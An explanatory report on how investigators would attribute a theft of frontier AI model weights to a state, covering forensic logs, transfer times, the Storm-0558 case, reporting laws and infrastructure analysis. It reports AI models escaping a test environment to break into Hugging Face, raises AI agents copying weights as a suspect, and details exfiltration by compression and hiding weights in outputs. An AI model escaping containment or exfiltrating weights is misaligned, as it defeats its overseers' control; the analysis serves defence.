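# Attributing the theft of frontier AI model weights to a state

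## What attribution of a weight theft has to establish

In computer security, attribution is a judgement, made with a stated level of confidence, about who carried out an intrusion and on whose behalf. The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer's permission. To attribute the theft of a frontier model's weights to a state, investigators have to show that someone copied the weights, identify who did it, and decide what part a government played.

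Nobody has yet had to publicly attribute a theft of frontier model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed and publicly documented case of such theft as of December 2025, though it mentioned other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. A year later, the press still describes weight theft only as a danger, as in Mehta's article of 5 December 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. This lack of public cases is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a developer could lose its weights without knowing.

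### A theft that removes nothing

Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, a great deal of collected and cleaned data, and years of work on algorithms, and the weights are the product of all three. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government would handle AI emergencies, quotes security researchers who single out weights for special protection because, in some cases, a thief could use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, goes further and treats access to the weights as functionally the same as having trained the model.

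The more cautious wording is probably better. A thief still needs powerful computers and suitable software to run the model, and does not get the staff who will build the next one. But the weights are the expensive part, and *Certified Safe* describes them as amounting to a single computer file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy or switch it off. Many safeguards are built into the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version.

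Copying model weights leaves the original file unchanged, so the developer's service keeps running and no customer complains. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, the standard academic account of how attribution works, observe that saboteurs try to maximise direct harm to the victim, while those who collect information try to avoid any, so that they can stay hidden and collect more. They also point out that organisations decide how much to spend on an investigation by looking at the damage, so an intrusion with no visible damage may never be properly investigated.

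An inquiry into a weight theft may therefore start late, and with evidence from outside the developer's network. Rid and Buchanan note that senior leaders sometimes learn of an intrusion before the technical staff do, from an intelligence report rather than a network alarm. For weights, the first hint could be an intercepted message or a rival's model that behaves too much like the developer's own.

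### The questions inside "who did it?"

"Who did it?" sounds like one question, but for a stolen model it contains at least five:

- Which machine gave the commands and received the file?
- Which person was using that machine?
- Which organisation employed or instructed that person?
- Which government, if any, does the organisation answer to?
- Did that government direct the theft, tolerate it, or merely know of it?

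Identifying the machine used in a theft does not establish who used it or whether a state was responsible. A server in Shanghai may belong to a hosting company whose customer lives in Minsk, and an officer of an intelligence service may steal for private gain. According to *The Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution*, the most advanced states no longer find it hard to identify the machines behind an intrusion, but still struggle to identify the people, organisations or states legally responsible. Herbert Lin writes in a paper for the Hoover Institution that naming the ultimately responsible party is to a very large degree a legal and political matter, and that it also involves the factual uncertainty present in every kind of attribution.

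Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into three levels. At the tactical level, technical staff ask how the intruder got in, what software they used, and which files they took. At the operational level, analysts ask what kind of operation it was. They combine the technical findings with other information, such as the political context and the preparation the operation would have needed, to develop competing hypotheses about the attacker. At the strategic level, senior analysts and political leaders ask who is responsible, why they did it, and what response would be fitting.

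Attribution tends to become less certain as it moves from the technical details of an intrusion to motive and state responsibility. Log files can show how an intruder entered, but not why. A developer may thus be able to prove that its weights went to a particular server at a particular hour and still have no solid evidence that a government was involved. More technical detail does not close that gap by itself, as Rid and Buchanan warn.

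One of Rid and Buchanan's cases shows what it takes to trace an intrusion from a machine to a state. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike, was following an intruder who used the handle "cpyy". Registration data connected the handle to a man called Chen Ping. Hartley then found Chen's online photo album, where a folder named "office" held pictures of military hats and recognisable buildings. From these he worked out an address in Shanghai, which was the headquarters of Unit 61486 of the People's Liberation Army. Each step needed its own evidence, and the decisive evidence came from photos Chen had carelessly put online. Rid and Buchanan report that the security firms FireEye and Kaspersky were more sceptical of research into online personas.

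Governments can draw on sources that companies cannot. Rid and Buchanan use the intelligence agencies' word "aperture" for the range of sources investigators can bring to a case. Their example is Moonlight Maze, a long series of intrusions into American defence and research networks that came to light in 1998. The FBI was overwhelmed at first, but the Defense Department then added intercepted communications, human sources, and old aerial images of suspect buildings, which it used to check whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment there. The investigators eventually attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty, which they could not have done from the digital traces alone.

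AI developers seem to have noticed the difference. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. Former officers bring experience and good instincts but not intercepts, so a developer that wants to accuse a state will still mostly depend on a government's help.

### Degrees of state involvement

The last of the five questions needs a finer scale than yes or no. *Beyond Attribution* (Healey, 2012), a policy brief for the Atlantic Council, provides a ten-grade spectrum of state responsibility. Healey complained that analysts were fixated on the belief that they could say nothing about the responsible nation until forensic work had identified the attacking machines. He argued that policymakers often need to know "who is to blame?" more than "who did it?", and that they can approach the question of blame from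 the top down, by holding nations responsible for major attacks that come from their territory or that their citizens carry out.

| Grade | The government's part |
|---|---|
| State-prohibited | Forbids the attack and helps to stop it |
| State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Cooperates, but is unable to stop it |
| State-ignored | Knows of the attack and declines to act |
| State-encouraged | Encourages outsiders, who run the attack themselves |
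| State-shaped | Gives some support to outsiders, who still run the attack |
| State-coordinated | Coordinates outsiders, for example by suggesting details |
| State-ordered | Directs outsiders to attack on its behalf |
| State-rogue-conducted | Has lost control of members of its own cyber forces, who attack |
| State-executed | Attacks with forces under its direct control |
| State-integrated | Attacks with its own forces and outsiders together |

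People use the phrase "state-backed" loosely. The think tank interface applies it to every grade on the scale from state-encouraged to state-integrated. That definition is defensible, but it gives a patriotic hacker encouraged by a speech the same label as a military unit carrying out an order. State direction, meaning that a government ordered or controlled the operation, is much narrower. It covers the state-ordered, state-executed and state-integrated grades, and perhaps some state-coordinated cases. International law has its own tests for when a state is responsible for what such groups do.

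Healey's top-down approach suits attacks that a government could be asked to stop, but it fits a weight theft less well because the harm continues after the intrusion ends. For example, criminals might copy a model while their government knowingly ignores the theft, then sell the file to that government's army a month later. The theft would be state-ignored, near the mild end of the scale, but the army would have the model. Who is responsible for the theft and who has the weights are therefore separate findings, and for a frontier model the second may matter more.

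### Likelihood and confidence

Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets rules for how American intelligence agencies word such findings. It distinguishes likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable it is that something happened or will happen. Confidence is how good the basis for the judgement is, which depends on the amount and quality of the source material, the logic, and the analysts' grasp of the subject.

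For likelihood, analysts must choose from fixed terms, each with a range of probability:

| Probability | Term | Alternative term |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

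An analyst might express likelihood about a stolen model by writing, "Country A's military intelligence service probably copied the weights." The analyst might then express confidence by writing, "We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because two independent sources support it but we have not examined the server that received the file." ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid confusion.

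In an official accusation, "probably" can mean a likelihood of 55%, as the table shows, which leaves a 45% chance that somebody else did it. The security firm Sophos explains in its guide to these terms that a high-confidence judgement rests on consistent reporting from several sources, few assumptions and a low potential for deception, and may still be wrong. Confidence is also separate from likelihood, so someone who has tossed a fair coin thousands of times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%.

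According to a research paper by the National Intelligence University, or NIU (2024), which ODNI released five years after its completion, the directive never defined the confidence levels. Most agencies settled on low, moderate and high. All of them put the quality of sources first, but they disagreed about the other criteria, and some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question, or the potential for deception. So two agencies that report different confidence in the same culprit may be applying different criteria to the same evidence. NIU adds that likelihood and confidence are not fully separable, since both depend on much the same evidence. In its example, it makes no sense to call an invasion almost certain but have low confidence in that estimate.

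### The rival explanations

ODNI also requires analysts to identify and assess plausible alternatives, above all where the uncertainty is large. Rid and Buchanan explain the danger with an invented case. Saudi investigators find that a group of Saudi Shia activists attacked the state oil company, and are tempted to assume that Iran gave the order, though the evidence does not show it. An American investigator who expects to find China behind every theft of American weights is open to the same mistake. Any inquiry has at least these explanations to test:

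- **Remote intrusion by a state.** An intelligence service or its contractors break in over the network and copy the file.
- **Remote intrusion by criminals.** They may want a ransom or a buyer, and the buyer may turn out to be a state.
- **Remote intrusion by a competitor.** A rival developer saves itself the cost of training. Where companies and governments work closely together, this can be hard to tell from a state operation.
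- **An insider.** Someone with authorised access takes the weights or opens the door for others. Rid and Buchanan hold that investigators should never exclude this at the outset, and should think it more likely when the job required proprietary knowledge that is hard to get.
- **A careless partner.** A cloud provider, contractor or customer with a legitimate copy leaves it exposed, and nobody breaks into the developer at all.
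- **Distillation mistaken for theft.** Someone trains a model on the outputs of another, which copies abilities without taking the weights.
- **A copy made by an AI agent.** A model working with some autonomy moves the file, perhaps without any person having asked for it.

The type of data stolen often helps to narrow the list of possible explanations. Rid and Buchanan suggest that stolen credit card numbers point to organised crime, product designs to competing companies, and papers on military strategy to intelligence agencies. Model weights narrow the list less, because a criminal could sell them, a competitor could use them to save years of work, and a state may want them for its army. More than one explanation can also be true, as when a foreign intelligence service recruits an insider.

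Investigators who begin with a suspiciously similar foreign model have to rule out distillation before they look for evidence of weight theft. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in an OpenAI process that let researchers at the security firm Xint move reasoning traces, the record of a model's intermediate steps, from one model to another. Such traces could make it cheaper to distil a rival. They are not weights, although a reader who saw only the word "stolen" in the headline could easily think they were.

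Until the summer of 2026, an AI agent would have seemed a far-fetched culprit. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, disclosed that an AI system acting on its own had broken into its computers. Five days later OpenAI said that the intruders were its own models (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*), which had escaped from a testing environment (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). Until then, an outside analyst would have had good reason to suspect a criminal gang or a hostile intelligence service. None of Healey's ten grades describes an operation that no human ordered, and an investigator who starts by asking which government was responsible may overlook the possibility that no government was involved.

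### What the present defences imply

How well a developer guards its weights affects which of these explanations is plausible. The usual scale, from the American research institute RAND, grades defences by the strongest attacker they should withstand, from amateurs at level 1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. Level 3 defences should keep out cybercrime syndicates and other non-state groups, but do not reliably stop a government's hackers.

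In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American developers. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at that level. According to Mehta, Anthropic had acknowledged in an August risk report that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques.

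A theft that gets past defences meant to stop criminals suggests a state, but for weights at level 3 this argument is much weaker than the similar one Rid and Buchanan make about Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Their argument is strong because hardly anyone but a state could have obtained the same centrifuges to test it on. If the companies fall slightly short of level 3, the thief could also be a capable criminal group, or an insider, whom defences against remote attack would barely slow down. A company-wide rating is also a poor guide to the security of the particular server or account that the thief used. A route that required months of preparation and several unknown software flaws would rule out nearly all the suspects, but an easy one would rule out few.

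## Reconstructing the theft from the developer's own records

Investigators need the developer's own records to find out how hard the thief's route was. Some of those records disappear within hours, so investigators spend most of the first days of an inquiry saving evidence.

### The first days

The most perishable evidence is in the memory of running machines, which holds the programs the intruder has started, their open connections and sometimes the keys they are using. Restarting a machine erases all of this. An engineer who responds to an alarm by wiping and rebuilding a server protects the service but destroys some of the best evidence. Investigators prefer to copy the memory first, then the disks, and then stop the automatic deletion of logs across the company. They also record who copied what and when, because a court or a foreign government that denies involvement may later ask whether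 anyone tampered with the evidence.

Next they set a time window, from the intruder's first known action to the last. The first estimate tends to be too short. If the logs go back only 30 days and the earliest suspicious login is 30 days old, the intruder probably arrived before that.

Investigators then list every place that held the weights during the period when the theft could have happened. These include versions saved during training, backups, copies on the servers that handle customer requests, copies at cloud partners, and copies researchers have kept for experiments. Each copy has its own set of people and programs that could read it. If the developer put a distinct mark in each copy beforehand, investigators may be able to trace a stolen file that surfaces later to the place it came from.

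With the list in hand, investigators compare the logs of who read the weights with the records of what left the network. Neither is strong evidence alone, because servers read the whole file whenever they start, and a company with millions of users sends out a great deal of data every day. But if an account that had never read the weights reads all of them, and a flow of about the same size then goes to an unfamiliar address, the weights almost certainly left. Comparing sizes fails if the thief compresses the weights, because they may read two terabytes and send out a fraction of that.

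| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open about the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of a running machine | The intruder's programs and open connections | Who was at the other end |
| File-access logs | Which account read the weights, and when | Whether the account's owner or someone with a stolen password used it |
| Login records | The device and network address behind a session | Whether the address is the thief's own or a relay |
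| Outbound traffic records | How much data went to which address | What the data was, and who controlled the receiving server |
| Door and device records | Who was in the building, or plugged in a drive | Whether that person was acting for somebody else |
| A hosting company's records | What the intruder kept on a rented server, and who paid for it | Whether the customer gave a real name |

Even a complete set of these records usually identifies only an account, a machine and a network address. If the account belongs to an employee who seems to have been the one using it, the inquiry becomes partly a personnel matter.

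Investigators will often find that someone could read the weights but be unable to tell whether the weights left the developer's systems. The lack of a log entry is evidence against theft only if a theft would have created an entry. Investigators can test this by copying a file along the suspected route and checking what the systems record.

### Transfer time and the surviving trail

Suppose a thief takes a two-terabyte file, the size of a model with a trillion parameters, and sends it out at one megabyte a second to avoid attention. The transfer takes about 23 days, or about 2.3 days if the thief first shrinks the file to a tenth of its size.

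Suppose also that the developer keeps its traffic logs for 30 days. How much of the transfer investigators can still see depends on how long after its end somebody discovers it and stops the deletion:

| Discovery after the transfer ends | Full file (23 days) | Compressed file (2.3 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | All of it | All of it |
| 20 days | The last 10 days | All of it |
| 28 days | The last 2 days | The last 2 days |
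| 30 days or more | Nothing | Nothing |

A short transfer is therefore no harder to reconstruct afterwards, and for a while it is easier. It helps the thief during the transfer itself, because the developer has two days instead of three weeks to catch it and a tenth as much unexplained traffic to notice.

The logs also have to cover the break-in, which probably provides more evidence about the intruder than the transfer does. If the thief spent 60 days inside the network before copying anything, logs kept for 30 days would no longer include the break-in when the transfer started. Logs kept for 180 days would still include it if the developer discovered the theft within about 97 days after the transfer of the full file ended.

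*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a thief could compress a model, which bears on whether a tenfold reduction is realistic. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but their compressed models have to work straight away. A thief can compress a model so heavily that it is badly damaged, then repair it with some further training. The paper reports sixteenfold compression for a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, though its figures work out nearer fourteen. After repair, the model scored 54.9% on a standard test of knowledge, against 56.5% for the original.

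The losses were larger for a model of seven billion parameters, though the researchers also gave it much less repair training. Its score fell from 70.5% to 65.5% with roughly fivefold compression and to 48.5% with roughly tenfold compression. They also suggest that a model of 70 billion parameters might shrink 160-fold, but they based that figure on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals and did not fully test what the compressed model could still do. Larger models did seem easier to compress, so a tenfold reduction is a fair planning assumption for a frontier model with a trillion parameters, but nobody has published a measurement at that scale.

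Brown and colleagues also estimated transfer times for a more careful thief, who controls a server running the model and hides the weights in its ordinary responses to users. Under their assumptions, stealing a 1.8-trillion-parameter model that sends people text and images would take about 118 days for the full file and under four days for one compressed 32-fold. If the developer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing on any given day, it would catch the full transfer about 11% of the time and the compressed one about 0.4% of the time. The researchers call the daily figure "highly situational", and the chance of detection depends just as heavily on what the service sends out. With text alone, even the compressed file would take about six months.

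Investigators would have to examine the customer accounts that received the data, because a theft of this kind would not appear in the traffic records as a large flow to an unfamiliar address. They would check when each account was opened, how the customer paid, and what the accounts had in common.

### The signing key that Microsoft could not trace

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. It downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts that reviewed major cyber incidents for the US government. Several of the board's sources linked the group to the Chinese government. The case is useful here because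 Microsoft identified the intruder without learning how the group had obtained the signing key it used to get in.

The State Department discovered the intrusion in mid-June, when an alarm it had written itself, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", went off. The alarm used a log that recorded access to individual mailboxes, which Microsoft sold only as part of a premium service. Few if any other victims had the log, and the board heard that few organisations examined it in detail anyway. Microsoft could switch it on for the other victims afterwards, but it would record only new activity. The missing logs made even the date of entry hard to establish. Microsoft first reported that the group had entered the Commerce Department's mail on 21 June, but later logs put the date at 6 June. British investigators could not verify Microsoft's claims about earlier activity, because the British victims did not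 have the log either.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, then ran the kind of test described above by imitating the group's method of exporting email. It concluded that the group could not have avoided leaving entries in the premium log. For customers who had the log, the absence of such entries was therefore evidence that the group had not exported their email this way.

Microsoft identified the group from servers the group used, while still wrongly assuming that the group had infected devices or stolen passwords. On Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting phones and other devices from victims to investigate this mistaken theory. Microsoft did not discover until 26 June that the group was forging login tokens, which a mail server accepts as proof that a user has already signed in. The group was signing them with a key that Microsoft had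 created in 2016 and had intended to retire in 2021.

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses for how the key got out, including an insider who stole it at its creation and a quantum computer that could break the encryption. For each one, a team tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could not happen the same way again, and that Microsoft would now detect it. In September 2023, Microsoft reported in *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* that the key had probably ended up in a crash dump (a snapshot of a failed program's memory) in April 2021. Staff had moved the snapshot to a less protected network, where Storm-0558 later took over an engineer's account. Microsoft had no logs of the theft "due to log retention policies".

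Microsoft added a correction to its article in March 2024, saying that it had not found any crash dump containing the key, though its leading hypothesis was still that a mistake by its staff had let the key out. The board said Microsoft had known soon after publication that the article was wrong but took six months to correct it. The board considered the loss of a key by unknown means far more serious than an explained loss, because the victim cannot tell whether it has fixed the weakness that led to the loss.

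After the intrusion, Microsoft agreed to switch on the logs in customer accounts and to raise their default retention from 90 days to 180, according to a CISA statement in an article that Vulners reposted. These changes would have helped investigate the stolen email, but not the theft of the key if the group took it in 2021, two years before anyone noticed.

An AI developer could likewise have good reason to think that a particular group had been inside its network, but no record of the weights leaving. It would be worse off than Microsoft in one respect, because a thief can run stolen weights on private machines for years without contacting the developer's servers. Storm-0558 had to use the stolen key on Microsoft's servers, and every use left a trace that investigators could study.

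### Expel the intruder or keep watching

An organisation that finds a live intruder must choose between removing the intruder at once and watching for a while to learn more. The board reports that Britain's cyber security centre faced this choice in 2023, when it had to weigh shutting down the compromised systems against leaving them running to study the intrusion and make sure the group could not return if the first repairs failed.

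Expelling an intruder limits the damage, but it also warns them. They can then wipe their rented servers, abandon their tools, and come back through a second entrance that nobody has found. When Microsoft cut off the forged tokens in late June, Storm-0558 almost immediately turned to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes. By then American investigators already had one of their best pieces of evidence, a copy of the disk from the group's rented server. The government had obtained the copy on 21 June, after serving legal papers on the American company that rented out the server, and it later revealed another compromised account at the State Department. If Microsoft had cut the group off a week earlier, the group might have erased the disk before investigators could copy it.

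Watching an intruder is riskier when the target is model weights. At one megabyte a second, the thief gets about 86 gigabytes more each day. That is 4% of the full two-terabyte file but 43% of the compressed one, so a team that waits over a weekend may lose nearly all of the compressed file. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less to a thief than the whole. If that is right, stopping a transfer is very valuable even at a late stage, and little that investigators could learn by waiting would justify letting it finish.

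Once the weights have been stolen, expelling the intruder will not bring them back, and the developer may learn more by watching, provided it can keep its other models out of reach. It may also be able to block outbound transfers without cutting off the intruder's access, though a competent intruder will soon notice that no data is arriving.

Microsoft's experience suggests that investigators can sometimes expel an intruder and keep learning about the intrusion. After Microsoft cancelled the stolen key, no legitimate system was signing anything with it, so any further use had to be the intruder's. The group kept trying to use the key, and its failed attempts helped Microsoft work out how far the group's access had reached. A developer could monitor a disabled account or a cancelled password in the same way.

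### Who has to be told

A developer can hardly accuse a state without a government's help, so it has good reason to contact that government early. Companies still hesitate to do so. In 2023, Microsoft delayed contacting CISA because it did not yet know the root cause of the intrusion and wanted more certainty before sharing data.

American law does little to require developers to report stolen weights. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 according to Cal OES, the state's emergency office, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". According to *California SB 53 September 2025*, the copy of the law in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, unauthorised access to weights or their exfiltration counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it secretly, the developer would probably not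 have to report the theft.

New York came close to a stricter rule. Under the version of the RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025, theft of model weights was a reportable incident if it could count as evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to the National Law Review. The legislature then amended the act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* says the changes brought it closer to SB 53, and an encyclopaedia entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, gives the amended act the same condition of death or injury as California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, notes that New York's reporting deadline remained much shorter than California's.

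| Law | When a weight theft counts | Deadline for the report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | If it results in death or bodily injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act as signed, since amended | If it shows an increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act as amended, in force from January 2027 | If it results in death or injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

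On a plain reading, the condition of injury can delay a report until after the logs of the theft have been deleted. If someone steals a model in January and a person dies through its use in June, the developer has nothing to report under this heading until June, months after 30-day logs from January were deleted.

SB 53 also treats AI and human culprits differently. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, even when nobody is injured. A developer might therefore have to report an AI agent that secretly copied its own weights, but not a foreign spy who copied the same file.

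A report to California goes to Cal OES, which may pass it to the federal government but does not have to, so the report might not reach the people who investigate foreign spies. An early report may also be wrong. Microsoft took ten days from the State Department's first call to discover the forged tokens, and a report filed within 72 hours would have described the wrong kind of attack. SB 53 lets developers file an amended report later.

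These rules may change. In September 2026 California's governor ordered state agencies to recommend ways of expanding incident reporting by 16 November, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, argues that California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. But in June a bipartisan draft bill in Congress proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and developers that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have separately committed to report serious incidents to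 the EU's AI Office.

### Whether the government is ready for the call

In 2024 *AI Emergency Preparedness* described a scenario in which a foreign state steals the weights of a very capable American model, probably with an insider's help. The developer wants to pause work on the model because its safeguards are not ready, but the theft happens while people are still discussing what to do. The thieves, unconcerned about safeguards, use the model to build more powerful systems. The study concluded that the government would have few options after such a theft. Most of its advice for the scenario was about prevention, such as locking down the data centre or disrupting the attacker's operations. For detection it relied mainly on intelligence agencies, which might learn of a planned theft in advance. The scenario assumes the thief's identity is known and does not discuss how officials would establish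 it.

The study's more general findings still matter for attribution. Developers had to give the government the results of safety tests and describe their security measures, but an employee who noticed something alarming outside a formal test had no obvious place to report it. A junior official who received a warning might not know whom to tell, and a senior one might not see why it was urgent. The study proposed a hotline with trained staff, government auditors inside the companies, an emergency office for AI, and regular drills.

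The federal reporting duties came from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which also made companies report who owned and possessed the weights of certain powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. State laws have since created official channels for reports, with the limits described above. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports as the second most important task in the field in 2026. They also ranked plans for responding to AI security incidents as the third most cost-effective area to work on, so two years after the scenario they still considered both unfinished.

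## Linking the intruder to a known hacking group

To identify the intruder by more than an account, a machine and a network address, analysts compare the traces in the developer's records with traces from earlier intrusions at other organisations. Intruders often work for years and reuse servers and code, so a match with an older case may help show who was in the developer's network.

### From shared traces to a named group

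An activity cluster is a set of intrusions that analysts group because they share traces, before knowing who is behind them. In 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, published its rules for building one. It normally wants at least two related events. In its example, a bank receives a phishing email with a malicious file, a second bank reports an infection with the identical file, and a blog post connects the file to a suspected phishing campaign. The analysts must write down why they think the link is more than a coincidence. The cluster's label, such as CL-STA-0001, contains only a number and a judgement about motive ("STA" means state-sponsored).

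A cluster becomes a "temporary threat group" when analysts are confident a single actor is behind it, usually after at least six months of observation. A permanent name requires high confidence and strong evidence from several reliable sources. According to Anvilogic, another security company, Unit 42 first published one cluster as CL-STA-0043 in June 2023, made it a temporary group in May 2024, and later named it Phantom Taurus.

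Other clusters stay provisional for much longer. Google has tracked one, UNC2814, since 2017. By the time it disrupted the group's operations in February 2026, Google had found 53 victims, according to Decipher's *Google Disrupts 'Prolific, Elusive' China-Linked Actor* (2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Exposing the Undercurrent* (2026), which describes the disruption, still calls UNC2814 only a "suspected" Chinese espionage group.

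A developer that has just lost its weights will not want to wait six months. Unit 42 allows a faster promotion when a major incident produces an unusual amount of good evidence, and a copy of the thief's rented server might qualify. If the traces match no known group, one of those groups could still be responsible, because any of them could have bought new servers and written new tools for such a valuable target.

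### How far a match should move the estimate

A match is useful only if it is more probable when one suspect is guilty than when another is. Investigators can use Bayes' theorem to update the probability that each suspect is guilty. For each suspect, they multiply the probability they assigned before finding the match by the probability of finding it if that suspect did it. They then divide each product by the sum of all the products, so that the resulting probabilities add up to one.

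Suppose investigators begin with a probability of 0.5 that State A stole the weights, 0.2 that State B did, and 0.3 that somebody else did. They then find that the server that received the weights also appears in a cluster that analysts attribute to State A. These numbers are invented, and real investigators would have to argue over each one.

| Suspect | Before the clue | Probability of the overlap if guilty | Product | After the clue |
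|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.300 | 0.90 |
| State B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.06 |
| Others | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.04 |

The probability that State A was responsible rises from 0.50 to about 0.90 because the overlap is six times as likely if A was responsible as if B was, and twelve times as likely as if one of the others was. If the overlap had a probability of 0.6 under all three hypotheses, the probability for State A would stay at 0.50, however striking the match looked.

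Suppose investigators find a second clue with the same three probabilities. If it is independent of the first, the probability for State A rises to about 0.98, but if it only repeats the first, the probability stays at 0.90. Repetition is easy to miss. A domain name and the server it points to may look like two clues but reflect one decision by the intruder. Similarly, a second security company that confirms the match may have taken the server's address from the first company's report.

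### Servers and domains

Infrastructure overlap is the reuse of servers, domains, accounts or certificates seen in earlier intrusions. Analysts usually start from an IP address in the victim's traffic records. They look up which domain names have pointed to it and who registered them. They also note the server's encryption certificate and any unusual settings, then search for other servers that share them. They can repeat these searches on each server or domain they find.

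A domain is generally a better link than an IP address, because it stays with whoever pays for it. *APT1* (2013), a report by Mandiant, an American security firm that now belongs to Google, describes a group that had broken into at least 141 organisations since 2006 and matches it to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army. Someone with the nickname "UglyGorilla" had registered one of the group's domains in October 2004 and still controlled it when the report came out more than eight years later, so two intrusions that used that domain were very probably connected.

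An address on a rented server is much weaker evidence. When a customer stops paying, the hosting company can give the address to somebody else, and one address may serve many unrelated customers at once. Unit 42 rates the credibility of evidence on a scale where 1 means confirmed and 5 means improbable, and it starts every network address at 4, "doubtfully true". Its analysts can improve the rating if, for example, they find the address written into malware that communicates with it during a live incident. In a weight theft, an address that received two terabytes clearly belonged at that time to the thief or to a relay the thief was using. It is harder to establish whether the same customer was renting it during the earlier intrusion, and only the hosting company's records are likely to settle that.

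Intruders also hide their location by working through other people's computers. APT1 connected to its victims through hijacked computers, which Mandiant calls "hop points", so that an attack could appear to come from almost any country. Over two years, Mandiant observed 1,905 remote logins to the hop points themselves, from 832 addresses. Of these, 817 were Chinese, and 790 of those belonged to networks in Shanghai.

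China's state news agency objected that hackers often route attacks through foreign computers, according to VOA. That is a good objection to relying on the address a victim sees, but a weaker one to Mandiant's evidence, which came from behind the first relay. Jeffrey Carr, who ran another security company, raised a better objection in *More on Mandiant's APT1 Report* (Carr, 2013). He pointed out that China had more free proxy servers than any other country, and that some were in the same address ranges as the Shanghai addresses Mandiant had found. Those addresses could therefore have been one more relay.

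### Relay networks and stale overlaps

In April 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies from nine other countries published the advisory *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices*. NCSC believes that most Chinese-linked groups now hide behind large networks of hijacked devices, mainly home and small-office routers. The operator connects to an entry point, often a rented server. The traffic then passes through several hijacked devices and exits from one that is usually in the victim's region. A developer in San Francisco might therefore see only a connection from a Californian household.

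The groups that use these networks often do not run them. A Chinese company, Integrity Technology Group, managed a network called Raptor Train, which infected more than 200,000 devices in 2024. Cisco Talos' *Winning 54% of the time* describes UAT-7810, a group that builds such networks for other hacking groups. MITRE's *FLORAHOX Activity* describes another network, made up of rented servers and hijacked devices, that several groups have used. So two intrusions that come through the same router may be the work of unrelated groups that use the same supplier.

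If all the customers of a shared network work for one country, an overlap is weak evidence of which group was responsible but still evidence of which country was. According to NCSC, however, legitimate customers also use some of these networks to browse the internet. Suppose the receiving server in the Bayesian example belongs to a network that takes outside customers, which raises the probability of the overlap under "others" from 0.05 to 0.3. The probability that State A was responsible is then 0.73 instead of 0.90.

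An overlap also becomes weaker evidence as it ages. Mandiant found in 2024 that an address might stay in a relay network for as little as 31 days, and that the contractors seemed to compete on how much of their stock they could replace each month, Computer Weekly reported. If an address appears in a theft in March and in an intrusion from the previous autumn, it has probably changed roles in between. In the example, once an overlap is so old that anybody might have had the address since, the three probabilities become equal and State A's probability falls back to 0.50. Analysts therefore need to know when each intruder used an address, as well as the address itself.

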